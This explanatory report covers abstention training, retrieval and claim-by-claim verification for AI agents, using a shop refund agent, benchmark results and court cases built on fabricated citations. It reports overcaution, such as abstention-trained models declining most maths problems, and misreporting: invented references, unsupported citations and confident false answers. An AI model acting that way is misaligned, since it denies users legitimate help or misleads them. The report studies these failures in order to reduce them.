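The most obvious drawback of this training is that a model may decline questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG's factual questions with their version of R-Tuning, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It declined 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. The "I don't know" labels did not cause the whole drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%. The model trained with TruthRL kept its accuracy, answering 84.6% of the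 problems correctly and declining 2.7%.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) provides an independent test using the video game Minecraft. The models tested could search a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. That copy contains the answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions, and the other 300 are about things the wiki covered only later. A good system should answer most of the 700 and respond that it lacks the answers to the other 300.

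They tested three small models that other researchers had trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. A shop whose agent behaved like this would have to pass more than half of its routine questions to staff.

Thakur and colleagues also plotted these three models against 27 others without such training, 13 of which they tested both with and without written reasoning. The three were on or near the line formed by the best of the others. They were more cautious, but no better at separating what they could answer from what they couldn't. One of the three came from *Abstain-R1* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to decline first and then name the missing information or ask a clarifying question. Models trained with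 TruthRL, RLCR or the binary retrieval reward may do better, but the test didn't include them.

Agents that search have an additional reason to give up early. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that models drift towards "lazy refusal" because declining is much easier than completing a multi-step search. Its method bases the reward for declining on an estimate of how often the model can answer the question, so the model gets little reward for declining a question it usually gets right. The method also lowers the reward if the model starts to decline too much during training.

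Caution learned on one subject may not transfer to others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on example refusals struggle to abstain properly in new domains. RLCR's calibration error was seven times as large on other tests as on HotpotQA. TruthRL's results on mathematics are more encouraging, but they come from one model. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the gains and losses could differ in size for the much larger models behind commercial agents.

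### Reasoning models and abstention

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and similar subjects. "I don't know" gets no reward, so one would expect this training to make that answer less common. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that standard training of this kind does make models more likely to answer unanswerable questions with unjustified confidence.

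*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions without a definite answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary information. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. These models got worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded correct answers.

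These models are now old, but Thakur and colleagues found something similar in newer ones. They gave 13 models that can run with or without written reasoning the 300 unanswerable Minecraft questions, without access to the wiki. Reasoning significantly reduced admissions of ignorance in eight of the models, by 14 points on average, and increased them in none. The models more often claimed that an item didn't exist instead of admitting that they didn't know it. The findings on reasoning changed when the researchers counted these false denials as abstentions. With access to the wiki, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

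Other evidence suggests that the problem comes more from the reward than from the reasoning. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* found that making 10% of the training problems unanswerable was enough for models to use their reasoning to recognise what they couldn't solve, with little loss of accuracy. Raising the share to 50% could hurt performance on ordinary problems. In RLCR, the model analyses its own uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

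Researchers disagree about whether larger models abstain better. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tend to be better at it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect, and Thakur and colleagues found no significant association with size or release date. So a team can't assume that switching to a bigger or newer model will make its agent better at abstaining.

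### An agent with a false document

This training mainly helps when the system lacks knowledge. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, adapts R-Tuning to models given retrieved documents, using a refusal as the target answer when the system lacks the knowledge. A false document is harder to handle because the system appears to have the answer.

Suppose a developer trains the shop's agent with TruthRL's reward on questions for which some of the retrieved pages are outdated. If the answer key contains the real policies, the agent gets −1 for copying "30 days" from an outdated page and 0 for answering "I don't know". It can learn to rely less on pages with features that often accompanied errors in training, such as an old date or a conflict with another page.

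When nothing distinguishes outdated pages from current ones, the agent can learn only how often pages are wrong. If following a page gives the right answer 90% of the time, the best policy under RLCR is to follow every page and state 90% confidence. That figure is calibrated, but it is the same for current and outdated pages, so it doesn't help anyone find the pages that need correcting. If the developer took the answer key from the outdated pages, TruthRL would give +1 for "30 days" and −1 for the correct answer, "14 days".

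Even when a model is right to admit doubt, the customer is left without an answer. One question in *DeclineCraft* asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides, but the wiki pages available to the models predate the item. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning switched on, answered that the item didn't exist and so provided 0 points. Gemma 4 31B replied that its pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour and didn't contain the answer. That was the best reply possible with those pages, but the correct figure, 4 points, was in a newer page that the model didn't have.

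## Supplying evidence through retrieval and web search

An agent that retrieves the current wiki page can easily answer the copper horse armour question from *DeclineCraft*. But a search can return the wrong page, and the agent can misreport the right one or cite a page for information that isn't on it.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the shop gives 14 days for most refunds but only 7 days for sale items, and a customer asks how long she has to return a coat from the sale. An agent with a search tool goes through six steps:

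1. Decide whether to search. The shop's software can search for every question, or the model can choose.
2. Write the query. The model turns the conversation into search terms, such as "return period sale items".
3. Select passages. A web search engine returns a ranked list of links. In a company's own document store, the software often gives each passage a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings have similar lists, so the software can pick those closest to the query.
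4. Place the passages before the model. The software copies them into the model's input, often up to a fixed length.
5. Answer. The model writes a reply using the passages.
6. Cite. The model links each claim to the page that supports it.

An engineer can use the trace to find the step at which the 7-day rule got lost:

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The model answers from memory | There is no search call |
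| Query | The model searches for "refund period" | The query leaves out that the coat was in the sale |
| Select | The search returns only the general refund page | The sale page is in the store but not in the results |
| Place | The software cuts the sale page short | The page is in the results, but the 7-day rule isn't in the model's input |
| Answer | The model replies "14 days" anyway | The 7-day rule is in the input but not in the answer |
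| Cite | The model replies "7 days" but links to the general page | The linked page doesn't contain the rule |

In each of the first five rows, the customer probably hears "14 days", so her complaint won't help the engineer tell those rows apart. All six steps can also work perfectly even when the sale page is outdated.

### Finding the right page

A test on news questions suggests that current models have more trouble finding the right page than reading it. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI tested six models with web search every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, according to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 150 multiple-choice questions in six languages from BBC News reports. Four of the models answered more than 90% correctly. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, though it may have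 had an advantage on questions it had written. Accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when the models had to answer without the five options, as they would with a shop's customers.

A panel of three models then sorted the errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the search had failed to find a useful report. In another 32.7%, the model had found a report on the right topic, but its details didn't match the answer key. Some of those may count as errors only because they differ from the key. If another news outlet published a different figure from the BBC's and the model repeated it accurately, the model was faithful to its source.

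All six models did worst on questions in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, and they often cited English-language pages when the question was in another language.

The researchers also planted one false detail in each question and added the option "insufficient information to answer". Grok 4 got 70% of these right, and GPT-5 got 19%, barely more than the 17% expected from random guessing. A customer can easily include a false detail by accident. If she writes "since you allow 30 days on sale items, when does my time run out?", the agent may search for a 30-day rule that doesn't exist and then answer from the closest match it finds.

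### Pages that don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when the retrieved text is on topic but doesn't answer the question. It calls a text sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes the text sufficient.

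The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. An outdated page with "30 days" on it is sufficient for the refund question, so a sufficiency check won't catch a faithful error. The advantage is that nobody needs to know the right answer to apply the definition. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label pairs of questions and texts for sufficiency, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

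They then used these labels to analyse three public sets of questions. In Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts, the text supplied with the set was insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions, even though the questions are supposed to be answerable.

Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is welcome, because retrieval put the answers to many of the questions in the model's input. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident.

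Even when the text was sufficient, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer, so better search would not have eliminated all the errors. When the text was insufficient, they still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the text supplied half of the needed information and the models filled in the rest. Joren and colleagues think most of these correct answers came from facts the models had learned in training.

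These models are from 2024, and some recent ones seem better at noticing that a document lacks a figure. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, 2026), a test by the commercial research firm AIMultiple, used 204 questions to check whether models would invent evidence for a metric missing from a document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result is hard to compare with the others. Noticing that a number is missing from one document is also simpler than handling a web search that returns ten pages on nearly the right subject.

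### Real references and unsupported claims

An agent may cite a source that doesn't exist, or one that doesn't support its claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for both with a benchmark of 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test is instructed to cite a source for its factual claims.

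For law, research and medicine, the grading works as follows:

1. A model extracts atomic claims that come with a citation, and the software samples five from each answer.
2. The software searches for the cited source in up to five rounds and opens the full text of promising pages, including PDFs.
3. It picks out the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim.

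A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. For instance, one answer cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and stated that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, SimpleQA's designers required answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only the link would have missed the error, because the paper exists and the citation was correct.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader checks them for packages, imports and functions that don't exist, and marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds one. The table shows hallucination rates without search and then with it. The rates are shares of cited claims in the first three columns and shares of answers in the fourth, so the average mixes two denominators.

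| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the reduction came from research and medicine, and its programming answers got slightly worse. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved a lot on programming but not on law, where its rate rose slightly. That rise is probably noise, because changing only the model's reasoning setting moved the rate between 25.7% and 33.5%. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* reports that both models hallucinate about 30% of the time with search, which understates GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate.

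For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report two kinds of failure separately. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's wrong or invented references fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the second drop as much smaller. The second drop is smaller in proportion (65% compared with 82%) but larger in percentage points (54 versus 32).

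The two figures also overlap, since a claim with an invented reference usually fails both checks. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Research questions | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |
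| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |

For Claude Opus 4.5, search greatly reduced both bad references and citations of real sources that did not fully support the claim. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search removed most of the bad references but hardly changed the share of claims with the second problem. With search, that model's citations nearly always led to a real paper, but nearly half the time the paper did not fully support the claim.

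Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may have had only a title or a short extract when it described a paper's findings, so the fault lay partly in the step that supplies the model with text. Second, Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers.

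Claude's better score may therefore be partly due to sources that are easier to read. Whether an encyclopedia is an acceptable source is a separate decision. A hospital might allow its agent to cite only clinical guidelines and journal articles. That would be sensible source governance, but it could well increase the share of unsupported claims.

### How far to trust the HalluHard figures

The grading model also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The model's labels matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the content, while the two postgraduates agreed on 92.5% of the content. An error of that size can't explain a fall from 84% to 30%, but it makes differences of a few points hard to interpret.

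Under the grading instructions for legal cases, a reference fails if its year or page number is wrong, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. Some of the "hallucinations" are therefore true claims with sloppy citations. But the grader skips claims that have no citation, so a model could improve its score by leaving the citation off a doubtful sentence. The grader also doesn't count a claim as hallucinated if a technical problem stops it from opening the source.

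HalluHard does not test whether the sources are correct. Fan and colleagues deliberately exclude errors that come from outdated information, and an answer that accurately cites an old medical guideline passes both checks.

The benchmark is also hard by design, with half of the research questions drawn from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The models tested date from late 2025. Newer models may well do better, but these results don't show how much search helps them.

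Some agents write research reports with dozens of citations. HalluHard didn't test such reports, but as an illustration, if Claude Opus 4.5's HalluHard error rates with search applied to a report with 60 cited claims, about 4 would have a bad reference and about 14 would cite a real source that didn't support them. An audit therefore has to open the sources and read them, because a program that only tests whether links work would miss all 14 unsupported claims.

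The postgraduates took around ten hours to label the 120 or so claims, about five minutes each, because they first had to understand the papers. An organisation with many reports to audit could take a random sample of claims from each and record the two verdicts separately. If most failures are bad references, the agent probably needs a better search tool. If most are real sources that don't support the claims, the auditor should check the trace to see whether the model ever had the relevant passage.

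Quotations need a stricter check because the wording has to match as well as the meaning. In May 2026 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reposted on his blog an editors' note from *The New York Times* about a false quotation it had printed. A reporter had used an AI tool that summarised the views of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre and presented the summary as a quotation. The corrected article quotes a speech he gave, in which he did not call politicians who changed allegiances turncoats.

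### Mistakes that return in later turns

In law, research and medicine, the models hallucinated more as the HalluHard conversations went on. Each time a model answers, its input includes the whole conversation so far, and Fan and colleagues argue that it builds on its own earlier mistakes. They counted how many of the wrong references from the first turn of the research conversations came back later, for models without search:

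| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

The repeats show that an invented reference can reappear later in a conversation, but they probably don't fully explain the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of its 256 wrong references. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. In law, for instance, the second model was instructed to make them "specific and focused", and these models do worst on specific details. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the tasks becoming narrower, such as fixing one function instead of building a whole program. The experiment didn't compare the same question with and without the earlier mistakes in the model's input, so it can't separate these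 explanations.

An agent's memory creates the same risk over longer periods. If the shop's agent tells a customer "14 days" for her sale coat and saves that answer, it may treat the answer as established when she returns the next day. It would help if the agent searched again for each question that depends on the policy, or if it saved the page's text with its date instead of its own summary.

### When to search and when to decline

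A shop's policies, prices and stock change, so its software should run a search for every question about them instead of letting the model decide whether to search.

For general knowledge, whether to use search depends partly on how much the model can recall. In Google's FACTS tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of the recall questions correctly and 73.2% of the search questions, according to Hacks/Hackers. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% and 83.8%. The recall and search tests use different questions, so the gaps don't measure exactly how much search helps, but Claude Opus 4.5 probably had more to gain from it.

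A model's uncertainty is not always a reliable guide to when it needs to search. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some made up and others real but obscure. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the work was made up, and more likely to invent details when it was real but obscure. An agent that searches only when it is uncertain may therefore skip the search for names it only partly recognizes.

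The scoring rule from earlier, with its penalty of L points for a wrong answer, can include the cost of a search. Let q be the chance of being right from memory, r the chance after a search, and c the cost of the search in the same points. Searching is worthwhile if

max(0, r − L(1 − r)) − c > max(0, q − L(1 − q))

The zeros are there because the agent can always decline. Suppose L is 3. If a search raises the chance of being right from 60% to 90%, a question the agent should have declined (0 points) becomes worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so the search is worth making if it costs less than 0.6. If the search raises the chance from 95% to 97%, the expected score rises from 0.80 to 0.88, so the search must cost less than 0.08. The shop would have to estimate q and r from graded examples, separately for each kind of question. r can be lower than q, as in Claude Opus 4.5's programming results.

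Searches can be cheap. Fan and colleagues paid about 11 cents for all the searches needed to grade ten answers, or about 120 claims. The model also has to read the results, which takes time and computation, and more text doesn't always help. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 tokens to 6,000, somewhat more questions had sufficient text, but raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. Sampling ten answers to decide whether to search may well cost more than searching.

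After the search, the agent has to decide whether it has enough evidence to answer. Declining whenever the text is insufficient would lose the 35% to 62% of those questions that the models in *Sufficient Context* got right. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence:

estimated chance of error = σ(a + b × sufficient + d × confidence)

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, σ turns the result into a probability, and the software fits a, b and d to graded answers. The agent declines to answer if the estimated chance of error is too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this improved accuracy on the questions the models answered, by more than 10 points in the best case. On Musique it didn't help the weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, because the fitted weight on the sufficiency label was zero.

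This compromise suits questions where a right answer is useful even without support, such as trivia, but it suits refunds less well. If the general refund page excludes sale items and the agent can't find the sale page, the shop has nothing to back up an answer of "7 days", however confident the model is. The agent should search once more with a different query and then pass the question to staff, along with the page it found. If the same question keeps reaching staff, the sale page may be missing from the document store, or the search may be failing to find it.

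## Checking an answer claim by claim before it is sent

An agent may retrieve the right page and still draft an answer with the wrong refund period. The shop can catch the error by having software check each draft against the shop's pages before the customer sees it. Most such programs split the draft into atomic claims, look for evidence for each one, judge whether the evidence supports it, and then pass, revise or remove the claim.

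Suppose the agent drafts this reply to the customer with the sale coat: "You have 14 days to return a coat from the sale. You'll need the receipt. We refund the card you paid with, and return postage is free."

| Claim | Evidence in the shop's pages | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The period for a coat from the sale is 14 days | 7 days for sale items | Contradicted | Revise |
| The customer needs the receipt | Receipt required | Supported | Pass |
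| The refund goes to the card she paid with | Same rule | Supported | Pass |
| Return postage is free | Nothing on postage | No evidence | Remove |

The customer gets a correct reply about the first three points and no information about postage.

### Scoring claims and revising them

The scoring part of this procedure goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They grade a long text by the share of its atomic claims that a chosen source supports:

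score = supported claims / all claims

The draft above scores 2/4, or 50%. Min and colleagues deliberately define the score relative to a given source rather than a single global truth, so a claim that accurately repeats an error in the source still counts as supported.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the facts in the source don't conflict or overlap. All three can easily fail for a shop. Its document store may hold two versions of the refund policy, and a wrong refund period does more harm than a wrong remark about receipts. The score also doesn't measure what the answer leaves out, so a reply consisting only of "You'll need the receipt" would score 100%.

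*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) revises a text instead of grading it as FActScore does. Alvarez and colleagues describe it as searching for evidence about a finished passage, then revising the unsupported claims while preserving the passage's style and structure. Later verifiers mostly improve the judging step. MiniCheck, for example, aims to check claims against documents efficiently, and RAGAS tests whether each statement in an answer follows from the retrieved text. Both pool the evidence, so they can show that some document supports a claim but not which one.

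### Context lost in the splitting

A splitter can hide an error by shortening a claim. If the first claim in the draft becomes "The return period is 14 days", the verifier will find the general refund page, which does give 14 days, and pass the claim, even though the answer still misinforms the customer about her coat. A splitter can also cause the verifier to block a true statement, for example by turning "It has to be unworn" into a separate claim that doesn't show what "it" refers to.

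Each claim therefore has to make sense on its own, with its subject, conditions and dates included. Even then, a set of true claims can mislead. A reply that states the general 14-day rule without mentioning that sale items are different passes every check. The shop would have to compare the whole reply with the customer's question to catch the omission.

Alvarez and colleagues tested the rule-based splitter in their verifier, ProvenanceGuard, on answers to 59 medical questions. They compared its claims with a reference set that a separate process had extracted from the same answers. The splitter produced 382 claims, against 263 in the reference set, and about 246 of them matched. The other 136 or so mostly added work for the verifier. The roughly 17 reference claims with no match are more worrying, because a verifier can't check a claim it never receives.

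The splitter also did badly on details such as numbers, dates and identifiers. Among matched claims that contained such values, it preserved them exactly in only 56%. No person wrote the reference set, so these figures measure agreement between two imperfect methods. They still suggest that splitting deserves its own test. (ProvenanceGuard also extracts at most 20 claims from an answer by default, so a long report would need a higher limit.)

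### Which source supports the claim

ProvenanceGuard also checks whether the answer credits the right source. Take the earlier example of the answer that credits a patient's chart with a trial's finding about empagliflozin. A verifier that pools the chart and the trial's abstract would pass the claim. ProvenanceGuard processes it as follows:

1. Keep the sources apart. The software takes the tool outputs from the trace and labels each with its tool and source.
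2. Split the answer. Each claim keeps its exact values and any words that credit a source, such as "according to the patient's chart".
3. Route the claim. The software averages the embeddings of each source's passages and picks the source whose average is closest to the claim's embedding. Here it should pick the abstract.
4. Test for entailment. A small language model reads the relevant part of that source and chooses one of three labels: entailment (the text supports the claim), contradiction, or neutral (the text settles nothing).
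5. Compare literal values. If the claim includes a percentage that isn't in the abstract, the software treats the claim as unsupported even if the model chose "entailment".
6. Apply a threshold. A classifier combines these signals into a probability that the source supports the claim. The claim fails if the probability is below 0.65.
7. Compare the sources. The abstract supports the claim but the answer credits the chart, so the software blocks the answer.

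The routing step calculates

r(s) = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

chosen source = the s with the highest cos(q, r(s))

Here e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the passages in source s, and q is the embedding of the claim. The function cos is the cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction.

The classifier in the sixth step is a random forest, which averages the votes of 400 small decision trees. Its inputs include the routing score, the entailment label, the number of missing values, and the overlap in wording between claim and source. Alvarez and colleagues trained it on 1,597 labelled claims. They chose the threshold by trying values from 0.01 to 0.99 on another 367 claims and keeping the value that gave the highest F1.

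Many answers don't name their sources. The software then assumes that claims about a particular patient come from the records and that general medical claims come from the literature. When it can't tell, it marks the attribution as unavailable.

The appendix shows the same error in reverse. An answer states that a fictional patient, Felipe Costa, has active asthma "according to PubMed evidence". His record confirms the asthma, so the claim passes the support test, but it credits the wrong source, since PubMed is a database of medical papers. The repaired sentence credits the patient's history instead.

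A source label can also get lost when several agents handle a claim in turn. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how often each agent passes on the label intact. An agent's output counts as intact only if it states the claim readably, keeps the support status, source and evidence the agent received, and correctly records the steps so far. The measure compares each output with what the agent received, so a false "supported" label that every agent copied accurately would pass.

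### Errors caught and good claims blocked

Alvarez and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on 361 claims from 40 answers kept out of its training. Of these claims, 222 had support and 139 should have been blocked.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be blocked | 138 | 1 | 139 |
| Supported | 67 | 155 | 222 |
| Total | 205 | 156 | 361 |

The verifier blocked 138 of the 139 bad claims, a recall of 99.3%. It also blocked 67 of the 222 good claims (30%), so 138 of the 205 blocked claims were bad, a precision of 67.3%. Of the 156 claims that passed, only one was bad, compared with more than one in three before the check.

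The verifier wrongly blocks good answers more often than good claims, because one failed claim blocks the whole answer. The held-out answers had about nine claims each. If each good claim had an independent 30% chance of being wrongly blocked, an answer with nine good claims would have only a 4% chance of passing. The mistakes probably cluster in some answers, since 108 of the 281 answers in the full collection passed.

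The published scores for a different version of the classifier imply that it missed about 10 bad claims instead of 1 and wrongly blocked about 48 good ones instead of 67. The more cautious version, which catches 9 more bad claims but blocks 19 more good ones, is the better choice if letting a bad claim through does more than about twice as much harm as blocking a good one. That is plausible for claims about a patient's medication and less so for claims about a shop's opening hours.

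Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, reports a similar trade-off for a tool that mainly checks reported actions. On 60 live traces, the tool caught 96% of the hazards but also flagged 38% of the harmless traces.

Alvarez and colleagues ran four evidence-pooling verifiers on the same 361 claims. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Verifier | Bad claims caught (of 139) | Good claims blocked (of 222) | F1 |
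|---|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | 138 | 67 | 0.802 |
| MiniCheck | 135 | 71 | 0.783 |
| RAGAS Faithfulness | 124 | 64 | 0.758 |
| AlignScore | 131 | 126 | 0.662 |
| SummaC-ZS | 61 | 80 | 0.436 |

SummaC-ZS had a lower F1 than the 0.556 that a program would get by blocking every answer. MiniCheck did almost as well as ProvenanceGuard, and with only 40 answers the difference could easily be due to chance. For a shop that keeps all its policies in one place, MiniCheck would probably do just as well. The reason to choose ProvenanceGuard is that it can check which source an answer credits.

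There is less evidence that ProvenanceGuard can catch a fact credited to the wrong source. The 361 claims included no confirmed case of this error, and it had little chance to occur because each trace drew on only one family of sources. Alvarez and colleagues therefore made 50 test cases by swapping the credited source. ProvenanceGuard caught all 50, though each had only one obvious swap. Because the researchers planted the swaps, the result does not show how often agents make this mistake on their own.

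Picking the exact source also got much harder with more candidates. On the held-out claims, ProvenanceGuard picked the right source 85.8% of the time, but no claim had more than two candidates, so guessing would have been right at least half the time. On a harder set of 263 claims with many similar sources, it picked the right source 50.3% of the time, and got both the source and its relation to the claim right only 22.9% of the time. It still blocked bad claims well, with an F1 of 0.846.

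Results were weakest for claims with a plausible match in the wrong chart or the wrong patient's record, where both source and relation were correct only 12.7% of the time. This is a serious gap for a hospital. The attribution check compares kinds of source, such as records and literature, so it may not detect that a fact came from another patient's record.

ProvenanceGuard doesn't check whether a source is correct, so it should also pass an answer that accurately repeats an error from the trial abstract and attributes it to the abstract.

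### Repairs and shared mistakes

When ProvenanceGuard blocks an answer, it tries to rewrite the failed claims using the evidence, credit the right source or delete what it can't support. It then rechecks the result. It blocked 173 of the 281 answers in the full collection, and all 173 passed after repair. But in 144 of them, the software had replaced the content it still couldn't verify with a cautious reply that made no claim. The other 29 passed without that fallback.

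A success rate of 100% therefore mostly shows that the software can block unverified claims. A cautious non-answer may be little better than an error message to the person who asked. On the harder set, only 2 of 59 repairs ended in the fallback, but 47 of the others were rewrites that restated the evidence. Alvarez and colleagues didn't test whether these rewrites answered the questions well.

The same verifier also judged its own repairs. If it can't detect a certain kind of error, a repair containing that kind of error will pass. More generally, a check helps only to the extent that the checker and the writer make different mistakes. If a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and a verifier whose mistakes are unrelated misses 10% of those errors, 1% of all claims are errors that get through. If the verifier misreads the same sentences as the model and misses half the errors, that figure rises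 to 5%.

A model asked to check its own answer may repeat its misreading. A different model may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages, and it can approve a false claim from memory even though no document supports it. ProvenanceGuard reduces the risk of approval from memory by using a small model that only compares a claim with the text it is given. Developers can also plant errors of the kind their agent makes and count how many the verifier misses.

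Shared mistakes can also affect the answer key. Alvarez and colleagues labelled the test claims by giving two different prompts to the same small model, Gemma 4 E4B. The two sets of labels agreed on 350 of the 361 claims, but they could agree because the model made the same mistake twice. Human experts then reviewed all 361 labels, which makes the test result more credible, but they didn't review the claims used for training.

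### Looking up whether a citation exists

The easiest check is to have software extract each citation from the draft and look it up in a catalogue of real works. This doesn't require anyone to judge meaning. When people have skipped this step, fabricated citations have ended up in court filings.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

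The growth may have slowed. Research reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) found that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully or using better tools, but judges may also have stopped writing about every incident.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, and it doesn't track all fake citations. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, so the database's total is not a count of punished lawyers. The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained no errors.

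One of the best-documented cases is a trademark dispute in New York, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts how the defendant's lawyer found cases through an internet search, wrote a brief and ran it through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 did not exist, and some of the others had quotations credited to the wrong source. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

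The three rounds of review evidently didn't prevent the errors, though it's unclear from the lawyer's account what he asked the AI to check. Looking up all 60 cases would have exposed the 14 missing ones. A reader can't reliably spot such citations by their appearance. In an Arizona case described by Cronkite News (2025), three invented cases had case numbers and the initials of judges who worked at the court. In all, the judge found 12 of the brief's 19 citations "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

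The software has to consult records that the model didn't write. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers answered a challenge by submitting copies of the disputed judgments. Charlotin records that ChatGPT had generated those copies too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the free tools that the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, builds for comparing citations with court records. A failed lookup is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model invented the citation, because the catalogue may be incomplete or the citation may contain a typing error.

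A citation that passes the lookup can still be wrong. LawDistrict, which sells legal documents, classified 3,609 errors in court cases. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives the shares in the second column below.

| Error | Share | Simplest check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Look up the case |
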